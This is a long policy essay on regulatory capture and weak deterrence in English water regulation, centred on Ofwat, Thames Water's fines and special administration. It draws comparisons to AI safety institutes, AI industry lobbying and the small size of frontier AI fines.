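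An industry can also reward a regulator for keeping quiet. Laffont and Tirole examined this in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991). In the earlier example of a menu of contracts, a company that needs only £80 million makes £10 million because nobody can prove what it needs. If an official finds the proof, the company would gain by offering anything up to £10 million for silence, perhaps as a well-paid job later. Laffont and Tirole propose putting less money at stake. If the menu covers three-quarters of costs instead of half, the secret is worth only £5 million, though companies then have less reason to save.

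A regulator may also serve an industry without wanting anything from it. If companies supply most of the information, the regulator may accept their view of a problem because nobody has offered a better one. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) explains the law professor Wendy Wagner's account of information capture, a version in which well-resourced companies gain an advantage from the volume of technical material they submit.

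People who meet often and have similar training also tend to see problems the same way. James Kwak, another law professor, called this cultural capture, and argued that regulators adopt the views of people they identify with, look up to or see a lot. No one has to break any rules. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) likewise points out that capture often happens without corruption, through gaps in expertise, staff moves and influence over which questions get discussed.

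Ministers can steer a regulator too, because they appoint its board, write its guidance and can ask Parliament to abolish it. If they press it to help an industry, customers are no better off than if the industry had pressed it directly. But ministers may also want things the industry dislikes, such as low bills before an election, so political control is not always capture by industry.

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter set a demanding test for claims of capture. Anyone making the claim has to say what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it towards what the industry wanted, and show that the industry's own efforts caused the move.

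### Former regulators in the water companies

In July 2023 *The Observer* counted 27 former Ofwat directors, managers and consultants working in the water industry, about half of them in senior posts. Six of the nine large English water companies employed former Ofwat staff in key roles. Ross had joined Thames Water in 2021 and had just become its joint interim chief executive.

The prospect of such jobs gives Ofwat's staff a reason to be gentle with companies that might hire them. It could also give them a reason to be tough, because being tough can show that they know how to win arguments, which is a skill companies want when preparing for a price review.

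American studies have found both leniency and toughness in officials who later took private-sector jobs. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann, 2018) found that patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. But *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (Ed deHaan and colleagues, 2015) found that lawyers at the SEC, the American financial regulator, were on average tougher than their colleagues if they later joined law firms that defended the agency's targets.

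The difference may be that a lawyer wins cases in public, where future employers can watch, while an examiner makes many small decisions that few people notice. Ofwat's price decisions are public and companies examine them line by line, so its work seems closer to the lawyer's. Ofwat makes too few of these decisions for anyone to test this statistically.

Cox's record is also evidence against a simple story of capture. As chair, Cox publicly criticised companies for their high debts and offshore financing, and the 2019 price review set lower returns than the one before. Someone who has run a water company may be harder to fool about how it makes money. The moves can still do harm, because a customer who sees the former head of Ofwat running Thames Water can't tell whether the job was a reward, and will probably trust Ofwat less either way.

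### Was Ofwat too soft or too hard?

*The affluent and the effluent*, a 2023 report by the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee, said that Ofwat had kept bills low at the expense of investment, and that Ofwat and the Environment Agency needed to do more to hold companies to account for pollution. The criticism about pollution fits Stigler's theory better than the one about bills, which fits badly because water companies earn a return on what they invest and would normally prefer higher spending and higher bills.

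The best evidence that Ofwat was too generous is the Public Accounts Committee's 2016 conclusion that companies made windfall gains of at least £1.2 billion between 2010 and 2015 because Ofwat had overestimated their borrowing and tax costs. Policy had moved in the industry's favour, but much of the gain came from a fall in interest rates that companies had not caused. Ofwat later linked part of the allowed return to market borrowing costs, which a captured regulator would have been slow to do.

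Ofgem similarly seems to have made an expensive mistake and then corrected it. It overpaid the energy networks by an estimated £800 million in the price controls that began in 2013, then went back to shorter controls and cut returns. Nine network companies appealed, and in 2021 the Competition and Markets Authority largely upheld the lower return on equity.

When the Independent Water Commission took evidence, investors and water companies called Ofwat adversarial, unpredictable and "transactional". They said it stayed at arm's length, knew too little about how each company worked, and became combative when a company raised its own problems. They also said it allowed lower returns than those in comparable sectors in Britain and abroad. The commission found that the industry and its investors had particularly low confidence in Ofwat.

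Companies have an interest in saying that their regulator is too harsh, so their complaints alone prove little. The penalties they faced are better evidence. In the first four years after the 2019 price review, penalties for poor performance wiped out the return that Ofwat had allowed shareholders at four companies, which makes it hard to argue that Ofwat served those companies' investors. Ofwat disputed the charge that it cared too much about low bills, and told the Lords committee in 2022 that it had not rejected any scheme in the 2019 review as unaffordable. But some companies may not have proposed schemes that they expected Ofwat to refuse.

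### What ministers wanted

The Independent Water Commission found that governments had encouraged light regulation. Its finding rested at least partly on what Ofwat told it, and Ofwat had good reason to want others to share the blame, but the finding is also supported by the 2011 review, which told Ofwat to keep out of the details of companies' business. Ofwat also lacked powers that only Parliament could give it. Until 2021 it could not change a company's licence without the company's consent, which made it difficult to stop owners building up debt.

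According to Mondaq, the commission also believed that pressure from both government and the regulator to keep bills down was an important cause of what now looks like underinvestment between 2009 and 2024. Ministers have since blamed the regulators for the result. A government witness told MPs that regulation had been "weak" and "light touch", according to a transcript published by UK Parliament.

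Low bills and light oversight suited ministers, and the combination also suited some owners. A long-term investor loses if the regulator holds down bills and investment. But an owner who wants cash quickly can accept low bills as long as nobody checks the pipes too closely. Companies replaced only about a third of the water mains that Ofwat had funded for 2020 to 2025, and Ofwat let them keep the money. So some companies benefited from the arrangement without having to persuade Ofwat of anything.

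Ministers did not always push for lower bills. In *Water after the Cunliffe Commission*, the economist Helm credits the government with not intervening in the latest price increases. He adds that intervening might have put three or four companies into administration, so ministers had their own reasons to hold back.

The best-supported form of capture is dependence on the industry's information. Ofwat knew the companies might exaggerate, and it distrusted their maintenance claims enough to refuse money that some of them needed, but it had few facts of its own to use instead. A shared outlook may explain why it did so little about that. Ofwat's economists and the companies' regulation directors, some of them former colleagues, spent years arguing about statistical models, but both worked in a system in which hardly anyone inspected the pipes, and Ofwat employed no chief engineer.

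Critics now make a different accusation, aimed at ministers. In November 2026 Zack Polanski, the Green Party leader, suggested that Labour's ties to the privatised water industry explained a decision to shelve plans to put Thames Water into special administration (Mortimer, 2026, *Zack Polanski Attacks Labour's Water Industry Links*). Labour MPs denied any undue influence. Alistair Carmichael, who chairs the Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee, also thinks Thames should already have gone into special administration. But a government might have reasons unrelated to lobbying for not taking over a company with such large debts. Ties between a party and an industry don't meet Carpenter's test without evidence that they changed the decision.

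### Knowledge comes with closeness

The Independent Water Commission recommended a supervisory approach that would give the new water regulator much of the knowledge that Ofwat lacked. The team assigned to each company would talk to the company's managers at every level and step in before problems became serious. The team would also spend much of its time with people who have a large financial interest in influencing its decisions.

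Suppose the statistical models put a company's efficient costs at £80 million a year, while the team supervising the company, after a year of visits, puts them at £100 million. If the two estimates count equally, the company gets £90 million, so the team's opinion is worth £10 million a year to it. The extra money corrects an error in the models if the company's pipes are unusually bad, but customers overpay if its managers were just persuasive. Nobody outside the team's conversations with the company can easily tell which has happened, so supervision resembles patent examination more than Ofwat's published price decisions do.

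Closeness to a company also makes it harder for a regulator to admit failure. A team that has discussed a company's maintenance plan for three years will share the embarrassment if the plan goes wrong. The commission saw a risk that people would think the regulator had taken responsibility for the company, and insisted that the company must remain responsible for obeying the law.

The commission's main protection against capture is consistent supervision across teams. It wants the regulator to publish an account of how supervision works, and notes that similar regulators use manuals and internal reviewers to keep their teams to the same approach. A reviewer who sees that one team always sides with its company can ask why. The commission also wants every licence to require the company to be open and cooperative with the regulator. This legal duty would let supervisors insist on answers, so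 they would have less need to stay on good terms with the company's staff.

The regulator will also need staff who can judge what companies tell them. The Institute for Government asked how easily the regulator could develop and keep the expertise needed for supervision. A supervisor who knows little about sewage treatment would be close to the company and easy to mislead, which is worse than Ofwat's distance from the companies.

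### Rules on changing jobs

The Independent Water Commission proposed notice or cooling-off periods, during which departing staff would lose access to sensitive information before starting a new job. It wanted the government to consider applying these restrictions to more senior staff, while still letting people with useful skills join the regulator. It did not say how long the periods should last.

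The length of a cooling-off period matters. Water companies and their regulator negotiate over five-year periods, so an official who leaves during a price review and waits six months will still know things useful to a company. However, Ross joined Thames Water more than three years after leaving Ofwat, so even a two-year wait would not have prevented the best-known move. Cooling-off periods can protect confidential information, but they do much less to stop officials from hoping for a good job later or from sharing the companies' way of thinking.

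In November 2026, the Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee warned that the new regulator might be captured. It asked for strict limits on recruitment between the regulator and water companies, audits by the environment department, and independent analysis from regional water authorities. Carmichael wanted stronger oversight "without getting too close for comfort".

An audit by a government department could reveal favours to companies, but it would also give ministers another way to pressure the regulator, and ministers helped to cause this industry's problems. The regional analysis may not be very independent either, since the government has replaced the proposed authorities with weaker councils.

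Better pay might do more than a ban, because staff who earn a competitive salary have less reason to court the companies. The commission wants to exempt the regulator from public sector pay controls, and the Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee wants permit fees and levies on companies to fund competitive salaries. Although this money would come from the industry, a company couldn't withhold a levy to punish the regulator, because it would have a legal duty to pay.

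### What research says about capture in AI

Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy for an early study, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). They asked what capture would look like, which companies were trying to influence policy and how. The experts were mainly concerned about a lack of regulation, weak regulation, or rules that stressed some goals and neglected others.

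| Channel of industry influence | Experts who mentioned it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Control of information | 9 |
| Regulators' respect for the industry's status | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

These figures reflect what a small group of experts had noticed or feared, and don't measure how much each channel changed policy. There were hardly any frontier AI regulators to capture when the interviews took place, so the experts were mostly describing influence over lawmaking.

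In 2025, Thomas Metcalf's *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* warned that safety rules could end up serving established AI companies. The same year, *Anti-Regulatory AI*, by Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge, argued that companies can use technical safety work to avoid binding rules. Tran and colleagues summarise that paper as showing how technical claims about safety can steer oversight towards voluntary standards that favour AI firms.

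Metcalf's worry would apply to a law that cost every developer £20 million a year to comply with. A developer with £20 billion of revenue would spend 0.1 per cent of it on compliance, while a rival with £100 million would spend 20 per cent. The existing American laws don't fit this pattern well, because California's SB 53 keeps its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million of annual revenue. Yew and Judge's concern fits the present arrangements better, since they still rely heavily on voluntary testing and company-written safety frameworks.

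Tran and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of capture in documents instead of interviews. They collected 2,664 public comments on 40 American consultations about AI and used a language model to extract the evidence each one cited. Comments from government bodies, universities, trade associations and civil society groups contained between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many citations as business comments of the same length. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. If companies were overwhelming officials with technical material, their own comments should have been full of it.

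The study found little support for the idea that public comments alone lead to information capture. But trade associations, which often speak for the same companies, cited more legal and government sources than individual firms did, so companies may leave the detailed argument to them. Companies that cite less evidence don't necessarily have less influence. They can lobby privately, testify to Congress and brief journalists, and a comment from a leading AI developer may influence regulators even if it cites no sources.

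### Hiring from the companies under test

An AI institute needs people who understand how developers build frontier models, and most of those people have worked for the developers. Geoffrey Irving, the British institute's chief scientist, came from Google DeepMind and had worked at OpenAI. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, came from OpenAI. In the other direction, Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. Rishi Sunak, who set up the British institute as prime minister, became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft the same year, and said the pay would go to charity.

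AI companies can pay researchers much more than the British institute does. The institute has advertised research posts at up to about £145,000, which is generous by civil service standards. Anthropic has advertised research jobs in the United States at more than $300,000, plus shares that could be worth far more. Even an honest institute researcher could be influenced by the prospect of working for a company that might double their salary.

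The case for hiring from industry is still strong. An institute that refused to would have to rely on developers to explain their own models, and Ofwat's experience suggests that a regulator's ignorance does little to protect it from capture. Ball (2025), a critic of central AI regulation, says in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that by most accounts the British and American institutes have hired able staff despite government pay scales and slow hiring.

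Universities and non-profit testers also train people with the expertise to regulate AI, though AI companies fund some of their research. An institute can also teach its own staff by letting them test models, and it can keep someone recruited from OpenAI away from decisions about OpenAI. Shares are a harder problem, because a former employee may still own some, and their value may depend on a successful release. Requiring staff to sell their shares, or barring them from work on that company until they do, would help more than a cooling-off period.

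A short cooling-off period could protect confidential information better in AI than in the water industry, because details of a model may lose most of their value within months. But a year away from the newest models would damage a researcher's skills, and some would turn down a job at the institute to avoid it. Paying people during the wait would make it fairer but still unattractive.

Voluntary access adds to the pressure, because a developer that the institute offends may give it the next model later or with less information. The published record does not suggest that the institute has become lenient. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) said it had found ways round the safeguards of every system it tested. Its findings on the hacking abilities of OpenAI's models were also alarming, although they agreed with OpenAI's own rating. But published results can't show whether the institute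 toned down its findings in private or avoided awkward questions.

### Governments that promote and buy AI

Ministers have more direct control over the British institute than they had over Ofwat. Ofwat has its own board and has powers and duties set out in statute, while the institute has no statutory basis. Since the government broke up the science and technology department in July 2026, the institute has sat inside the Cabinet Office, which also took over spreading AI through the civil service. The institute lacks the regulatory independence that the Independent Water Commission called a "foundation stone" for investors' confidence in water.

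The British government has been both a promoter and a customer of the AI industry from early on. On 14 February 2025, it renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using the company's models in public services. It signed a similar agreement with OpenAI that July. The same month, the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

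A government that depends on a developer's models may be reluctant to hear that one is dangerous, because acting on the warning could disrupt its own services. Ministers who have promised growth from AI also have a reason to prefer reassuring advice. This can affect the institute even if no one lobbies it, just as ministers' wish for low bills affected Ofwat with little pressure from the companies.

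Buying AI also gives governments some power over developers. A department could refuse to buy any model that the institute had not tested with the model's safeguards off, and a developer might accept that condition for a large contract. This would work only if the people who want the model don't also decide whether it has passed.

### Political money and the leaked Anthropic bill

AI companies and their investors have started to spend heavily on American elections. Leading the Future, a campaign group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised about $125 million in 2025. It favours national rules over differing state laws, and its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want more AI safeguards.

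Stigler would have expected an industry to spend money on politics, but perhaps not to be divided over what it wanted. Because the two groups want different things, politicians can find funding on either side. That offers some protection against capture by a single industry view, but none for people whose interests no AI company shares. British law limits a party's national campaign spending to about £35 million at a general election, so money on this scale would have fewer uses in Britain.

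In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft AI bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Under the draft, anyone could evaluate models without a licence, and officials could block a model only by persuading a court that it posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that safety advocates thought the draft was weaker than the leading bill in Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

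The draft is a good example of agenda-setting, the channel that Wei's experts mentioned most. Companies often suggest wording to legislators, and they know things about AI that legislators don't, but whoever writes the first draft decides what everyone else has to argue against. The court test would also have put the burden of proof on officials even though the developer held most of the evidence, and "imminent" is a hard standard to meet for a model that has not yet harmed anyone.

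Anthropic was asking for a law, which a company that only wanted to avoid regulation probably would not have done. The draft never became law, and critics attacked it within days of publication. That is reassuring, but only about drafts that leak. Requiring legislators to disclose drafts they receive from companies would make this protection depend less on luck.

### Would one powerful regulator be easier to capture?

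Ball, who later worked on AI policy in the White House, argues that a central AI regulator would give every interest group one place to apply pressure. He worries mainly about teachers, doctors, lawyers, banks and media companies, whose work AI may replace. They could press the regulator to slow AI down, for instance by requiring a licensed professional to check its output. Ball accepts that regulated firms often shape rules to suit themselves, especially in technical fields where officials have to defer to the firms' expertise. But he is less worried about AI companies, because technology firms have rarely lobbied for rules that keep out competitors.

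Dickinson also distrusts new rules for AI but expects the largest technology companies to capture the regulators, because they have more at stake and are better organised than anyone else. Dickinson would rather rely on general laws, such as those on fraud and negligence, which courts apply to everybody. That would leave no specialist agency to capture, but courts mostly act after harm has occurred, which is a serious weakness if the harm could be catastrophic.

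Ball proposes that the government license several private bodies to oversee developers. A developer that chose to join one would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. Competition between the bodies might improve oversight, and they could pay staff more than the civil service does. But developers would have a reason to choose the most lenient body. Ball includes safeguards against this, but the government would have to enforce them, so developers could still gain by lobbying it.

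A narrow remit would answer part of Ball's objection. A regulator that may act only on catastrophic risks has no power to require that lawyers check contracts drafted by a chatbot, however hard lawyers lobby for it. But the remit would be hard to keep narrow. Parliament gave Ofwat a duty on resilience in 2014, the government brought it under an existing duty to promote growth in 2024, and a 2025 law required it to consider climate and environmental targets. Each addition had a respectable purpose but also gave somebody another reason to lobby Ofwat.

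## Why did fines fail to deter, and would AI penalties do better?

In November 2021, Ofwat began investigating how companies ran their sewage works and sewers. It fined Thames Water in May 2025, more heavily than any other company, but then gave it until as late as March 2030 to pay most of the money. For a company deciding whether to break the law, even a large fine adds little to the expected cost if it is unlikely or comes late.

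### How much a possible fine costs

In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker treated lawbreaking as a choice made by weighing the expected punishment against the gain. On this view, a fine deters a company only if its size, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, exceeds what the company gains from the offence. Delay weakens the deterrent because the company can use the money in the meantime.

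Suppose a water company that neglects a sewage works has a one-in-five chance of a £100 million fine four years later. That costs it £20 million on average. If the company earns 8 per cent a year on its money, it needs only about £14.7 million today to have £20 million in four years. So neglect pays if it saves the company more than £14.7 million today.

| Fine | Chance of paying it | Delay | Expected cost today |
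|---|---|---|---|
| £100m | one in five | four years | £14.7m |
| £200m | one in five | four years | £29.4m |
| £100m | two in five | four years | £29.4m |
| £100m | one in five | one year | £18.5m |
| £25m | four in five | one year | £18.5m |

A £25 million fine that usually arrives within a year deters more than a £100 million fine that rarely comes and takes four years. Becker pointed out that raising fines is cheaper for the state than catching more offenders, since inspectors need salaries. But higher fines stop working when a company can't pay them. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Steven Shavell analysed offenders whose assets are worth less than the harm they can cause. A company with only £30 million left has no more to fear from a £100 million fine than from a £30 million one.

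The calculation also treats the company as one person. A manager who puts off a repair may have changed jobs by the time the fine arrives, and the shareholders who gained from the delay may have sold their shares, so the expected cost to them can be close to nothing.

### Ofwat's wastewater decisions

Ofwat has announced these outcomes for nine of the companies it investigated:

| Company | Outcome | Amount | Date of decision |
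|---|---|---|---|
| Yorkshire | Redress package | £40m | March 2025 (proposed) |
| Thames | Fine | £104.5m | May 2025 |
| Northumbrian | Redress package | £15.7m | 2025 |
| Anglian | Redress package | £62.8m | September 2025 |
| South West | Redress package | £24m | September 2025 |
| Wessex | Redress package | £11m | December 2025 |
| Dŵr Cymru | Redress package | £44.7m | June 2026 |
| Severn Trent | Binding promises, no penalty | none | July 2026 |
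| Hafren Dyfrdwy | Redress package | £0.28m | October 2026 (provisional) |

The decisions came three to five years after the investigation started, so the example's four-year delay is realistic. Ofwat opened some individual cases later, including Severn Trent's in July 2024.

The amounts total about £303 million, but only Thames, of the nine, has to pay an ordinary fine. The others promised to spend money on reducing pollution or helping customers, and Ofwat dropped their fines in return. Black (2025), then Ofwat's chief executive, told MPs about Yorkshire's package in a letter that March. Your Thurrock's *Ofwat confirms £86m enforcement packages for Anglian Water and South West Water* reported the two September decisions, and Ofwat (2025) confirmed the Wessex decision.

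Several packages are larger than the fines they replaced. Dŵr Cymru avoided a £40 million fine, which would have gone to the Treasury instead of into environmental improvements, according to Water Briefing (2026). In a case separate from the wastewater investigation, South East Water, which had left customers without water, agreed in July 2026 to a £30.5 million package in place of a proposed £22.5 million fine (South East Water, *Ofwat undertakings*).

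A storm tank does more for a river than a payment to the Treasury, but a package of measures can cost a company less than a fine of the same size. The measures Ofwat secured in September 2025 include earlier delivery of 36 storm tanks and 45 screens that a company had already planned for 2025 to 2030. If a company borrows at 5 per cent, building a £20 million scheme two years early costs it about £2 million in interest, while a £20 million fine costs it the full amount.

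Dŵr Cymru has no shareholders to bear the cost of its £44.7 million package. The company can keep that cost off customers' bills, but the money still comes from funds that could have lowered those bills or paid for other repairs.

The smallest case took almost as long as any other. Hafren Dyfrdwy, a Severn Trent subsidiary in Wales, faced a fine of about £255,000 and instead offered a £280,000 package, nearly all of it for two storm tanks at one pumping station (Wallace, 2026, *Hafren Dyfrdwy accepts sewage failures as £280,000 redress package proposed*). The company has until 2030 to deliver the package (Reuters, 2026, *UK water regulator finds Severn Trent unit breached wastewater obligations*). It was already spending £11 million on storm overflows, so the package adds about 2.5 per cent to that spending.

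Severn Trent also broke the rules but was not fined. Ofwat's reasons were that the company had found the problems before Ofwat opened its case and had already invested £98 million in fixing them (Morningstar's *Severn Trent escapes fine in UK wastewater probe as reduces spills*). Letting it off gives other companies a reason to repair early, which they would not have if every breach were fined. But a company might wait until an investigation looks likely before it starts repairs. Severn Trent had known since 2021 that Ofwat was examining the whole industry, although the company says it began prioritising overflow monitoring more than ten years ago (Severn Trent's *Ofwat concludes wastewater investigation*).

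It is too early to know whether these decisions have changed companies' behaviour. Severn Trent reported 41 per cent fewer spills per overflow in 2025, and Hafren Dyfrdwy's average fell from 36.2 to 21.6, but the spring of 2025 was very dry.

Older fines brought no visible improvement across the industry. Courts fined Thames £20 million in 2017 and Southern £90 million in 2021, yet the median company's rate of pollution incidents has barely changed since 2015-16. Pollution might have got worse without those fines, so they may still have had some effect.

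### Fining a company that is short of cash

Ofwat fined Thames £122.7 million on 28 May 2025. The £104.5 million for wastewater was close to the legal maximum of 10 per cent of the relevant turnover. The other £18.2 million was for breaking rules on dividends. Ofwat called the wastewater penalty its largest ever, according to Farming News' *Ofwat fines Thames Water nearly £123m following two investigations into the company*, though Southern's 2019 package of penalties and rebates was worth more.

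Black said Thames had failed to offer an acceptable redress package, according to AJ Bell's *Thames Water hit with biggest ever fine over pollution and dividends*. As a result, the company with the worst finances had to pay the Treasury, while healthier ones could spend the money on their own networks. Ofwat also gave Thames six months to agree plans to fix its sewage works. Thames replied that the price review had not fully funded the investment needed.

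The fines were due on 20 August 2025. Thames asked for more time, and Ofwat (2025) agreed that it could pay £24.5 million by the end of September. It must pay the other £98.2 million on the earliest of these dates:

- 30 days after a financial restructuring that leaves it with more cash
- 30 days after it leaves special administration, if it enters it
- 31 March 2030

A minister confirmed that Thames paid the first instalment (Katz, 2025, *Letter from Lord Katz to Baroness Blower 13 November 2025*). If Thames pays the rest in 2030 and Ofwat adds no interest, the £122.7 million is equivalent to a cost of about £92 million on the day of the decision, discounted at the 8 per cent rate used earlier. River Action, a campaign group, called the plan a "sweetheart deal", according to The Independent's *Thames Water agrees new £122m fine payment plan*. Ofwat said the plan still held the company to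 account while recognising its efforts to raise money.

Ofwat had little choice, because insisting on immediate payment could have helped push Thames into insolvency and might have scared off the investors it needed. Thames's net debt reached £18.5 billion in March 2026, up from £16.8 billion a year earlier (Wraight, 2026, *Thames Water signs support deal with creditors holding over £12bn*), although the fines were less than 1 per cent of that. In August 2025 Great Yorkshire Radio carried a Sky News report that a rescue by the company's lenders might depend on how Ofwat handled the fines.

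Thames Water promised in its *Investigations update* (2025) that customers' bills will not fund the penalties, but the old shareholders can't easily be made to pay them either, because they had already walked away and written off their stake. Mitchell pointed out in *Thames hit with dividend and wastewater fines totalling £123m* that the new owners would in effect have to fund the fines. They would probably offer less for the company as a result, so its lenders would bear some of the cost. That might make other lenders more careful about financing heavily indebted water companies, but it would not punish former owners who took dividends or managers who have left.

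### The doom loop

A company in bad condition pollutes, pays a penalty, has less money for repairs and pollutes again. *Reject Thames Water investors and ensure new regulation prevents repeat* (2026), by the EFRA Committee of MPs that scrutinises the environment department, calls this a "doom loop". The committee expects Thames to incur more than £900 million in penalties over five years, presumably including money lost for missing price review targets. That is about a quarter of the £3.5 billion of new equity that the company's creditors are offering.

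Fines could threaten repairs at Thames, but that is a poor argument against fining companies in general. A healthy company can cut its dividend or ask shareholders for money, and the price review still gives it an allowance for maintenance, so the fine comes out of the owners' returns. Repairs are at risk only when a company can no longer raise money elsewhere.

Reducing fines for companies that can't afford them also gives owners a reason to have the company borrow heavily and pay them the proceeds, because it would then be fined less. A company with the same pollution record that had managed its finances carefully would pay the full fine. Owners should therefore have to give up something in return for any reduction, such as control of the company.

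The Independent Water Commission thought a failing company might need some relief from fines while it recovered, and Thames's creditors asked for this as part of their plan to rescue the company. The EFRA Committee opposed such relief because the public would see it as a reward for failure. On 1 December 2026 the creditors proposed setting aside £1.47 billion for future fines, according to EconoTimes' *Lenders Propose £10 Billion Package to Avert Thames Water Nationalization* (2026).

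Such a fund would keep fines from reducing the money for repairs. It could also deter pollution, but only if the creditors get back any money left over, so that every fine still costs them something. If they lose the whole fund either way, they have in effect paid the fines in advance and gain nothing by avoiding them.

### What the Water (Special Measures) Act changed

Parliament passed the Water (Special Measures) Act in February 2025, partly so that punishment would reach the people who run water companies. Ofwat's rules under the act ban a company from paying performance bonuses to its senior executives for a year in which it misses certain standards. A one-star rating from the Environment Agency or a Category 1 pollution incident, the most serious kind, triggers the ban.

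Defra's *Water bosses must not be rewarded for failure by another name* (2026) says the ban has blocked more than £10 million in bonuses since it began, including over £6.5 million in the last financial year, when nine companies triggered it. Defra's *Environment Secretary commits to take further action against water bosses over pollution* (2026) says companies caused six Category 1 incidents in 2025, and six chief executives will lose their bonuses because of that year's pollution results.

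Although £6 million is trivial for the water industry, it is a lot for the executives who lose it. Even so, some executives' total pay rose in 2025-26. Ofwat warned that retention payments and large, unexplained increases in basic pay could undermine the ban. It is taking evidence on executive pay until 10 December.

Replacing bonuses with salary could leave executives with less reason to prevent pollution. Suppose a chief executive has a £500,000 salary and could earn a £500,000 bonus for good performance. If the board raises the salary to £900,000 and cuts the bonus to £100,000, a bad year costs the executive £100,000 instead of £500,000.

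The act also lets courts imprison executives for up to two years for obstructing an investigation. An executive can't pass a prison sentence on to customers or to the next owner, so even a small chance of one may be a strong deterrent. But an executive who pollutes openly does not commit this offence, and it came too late for the alleged fraud at Southern. The rules for banks go further by making named managers answerable for particular parts of the business.

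The act's least dramatic change, making penalties easier to impose, may be its most promising. The Environment Agency can now impose some penalties on the balance of probabilities, when it previously had to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt. The act also makes penalties automatic for certain offences. In an October 2025 consultation, Defra suggested setting these at between £10,000 and £20,000. Defra now lists automatic penalties among the government's achievements but doesn't say how many the agency has issued.

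Small automatic penalties can add up to more than one large fine. At £15,000 each, penalties for Southern's 6,971 illegal discharges would have totalled about £105 million, compared with the £90 million fine it received almost six years after the last offence. But Southern had concealed many of its spills, and the agency can't automatically penalise spills it doesn't know about. Automatic penalties also give companies another reason to hide spills, so the penalties depend on the independent monitoring that the old system lacked.

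### Why MPs want to threaten special administration

The Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee prefers faster turnaround programmes and a real threat of special administration over ever larger fines. It also said that the Environment Agency's enforcement undertakings, in which an offender agrees to stop the offence and repair the damage, could be useful but had sometimes failed to deter.

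Special administration puts the investors' whole stake at risk without taking money from the company's repair budget. Even a small chance of it can matter. If investors have £3 billion at stake, a 10 per cent chance of losing it all is an expected loss of £300 million, nearly three times Thames's wastewater fine. If they think the chance is 1 per cent, the expected loss is £30 million.

They now have good reason to think the chance is small. No government has put a water company into special administration since privatisation. In January 2026 Angela Eagle, then a junior environment minister, told MPs that there was a "high bar" for using it (Hansard's *Tuesday 6th January 2026* (2026)). The company must be insolvent, or must have broken its main duties or an enforcement order so seriously that it should not keep its licence.

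The EFRA Committee found the performance rule for special administration so vague that using it alone would risk a legal battle. That makes insolvency the only credible ground, so a badly run company is fairly safe as long as it can pay its debts. The committee wants clear thresholds, and it wants the regulator to be able to order owners to put in new money, with special administration following sooner if they refuse.

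Ofwat's existing turnaround regime does much less. Ofwat placed Thames in it in 2024, after the shareholders withdrew. This brought closer monitoring and some extra protection for customers but did not change who controlled the company.

Energy provides a more encouraging example. When the supplier Bulb collapsed in 2021, the government put it into special administration, and it kept supplying its about 1.5 million customers with gas and electricity until Octopus Energy took them on. But Bulb was insolvent, so the case doesn't show that ministers would use the power against a solvent company that was performing badly.

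The negotiations over Thames Water suggest that the threat of special administration can have some force. In March 2026 the creditors offered to put in £3.35 billion of new equity and write off 30 per cent of the company's Class A debt, which makes up most of what it owes. In June Reynolds, then the environment secretary, objected that the offer would cost customers too much and delay environmental work, and said the government was ready for special administration.

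By December the creditors were offering £3.5 billion, a 40 per cent write-off worth £6.4 billion, and a "golden share" giving the government a veto over some decisions (Reuters' *Thames Water’s creditors offer $4.58 billion in equity in rescue bid* (2026)). The extra ten percentage points of write-off alone are worth £1.6 billion, about 13 times Thames's fines. The creditors may have had other reasons to improve their offer, but they clearly wanted to keep the company out of public ownership.

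Yet Thames has been in trouble for years, and the deadline keeps being postponed. In November 2026 it agreed with its main lenders to delay debts due in 2027 until March 2028, if a court approves at a hearing on 13 January. Thames has warned that special administration is likely if the court refuses. Investors in other companies may reasonably conclude that ministers will tolerate a great deal.

Ministers hesitate to use special administration because the government has to fund the administrator before it can recover anything from a sale. In the June debate, the Conservatives said nationalising Thames could cost £20 billion. Reynolds replied that special administration was not nationalisation, and that the state would try to get its money back at the end. Even so, a government short of money will tend to delay.

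### Eight minutes of revenue

Frontier AI laws in Europe and the United States rely on fines too, but of very different sizes.

| Law | Maximum fine | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | $1m per violation | Since January 2026 |
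| New York's RAISE Act | $1m for a first violation, $3m for later ones | From January 2027 |

None of the three has yet led to a publicly known fine. In Europe and New York, the powers are new or not yet in force, so the lack of fines there is no sign of leniency, but California has had its powers for nearly a year.

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, as Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). At that rate the company takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. Thames's wastewater fine was about 9 per cent of its turnover for the relevant year, or roughly a month's revenue. A court might count each false statement or late report as a separate violation of SB 53, but it would have to count hundreds for the total penalty to matter to Anthropic.

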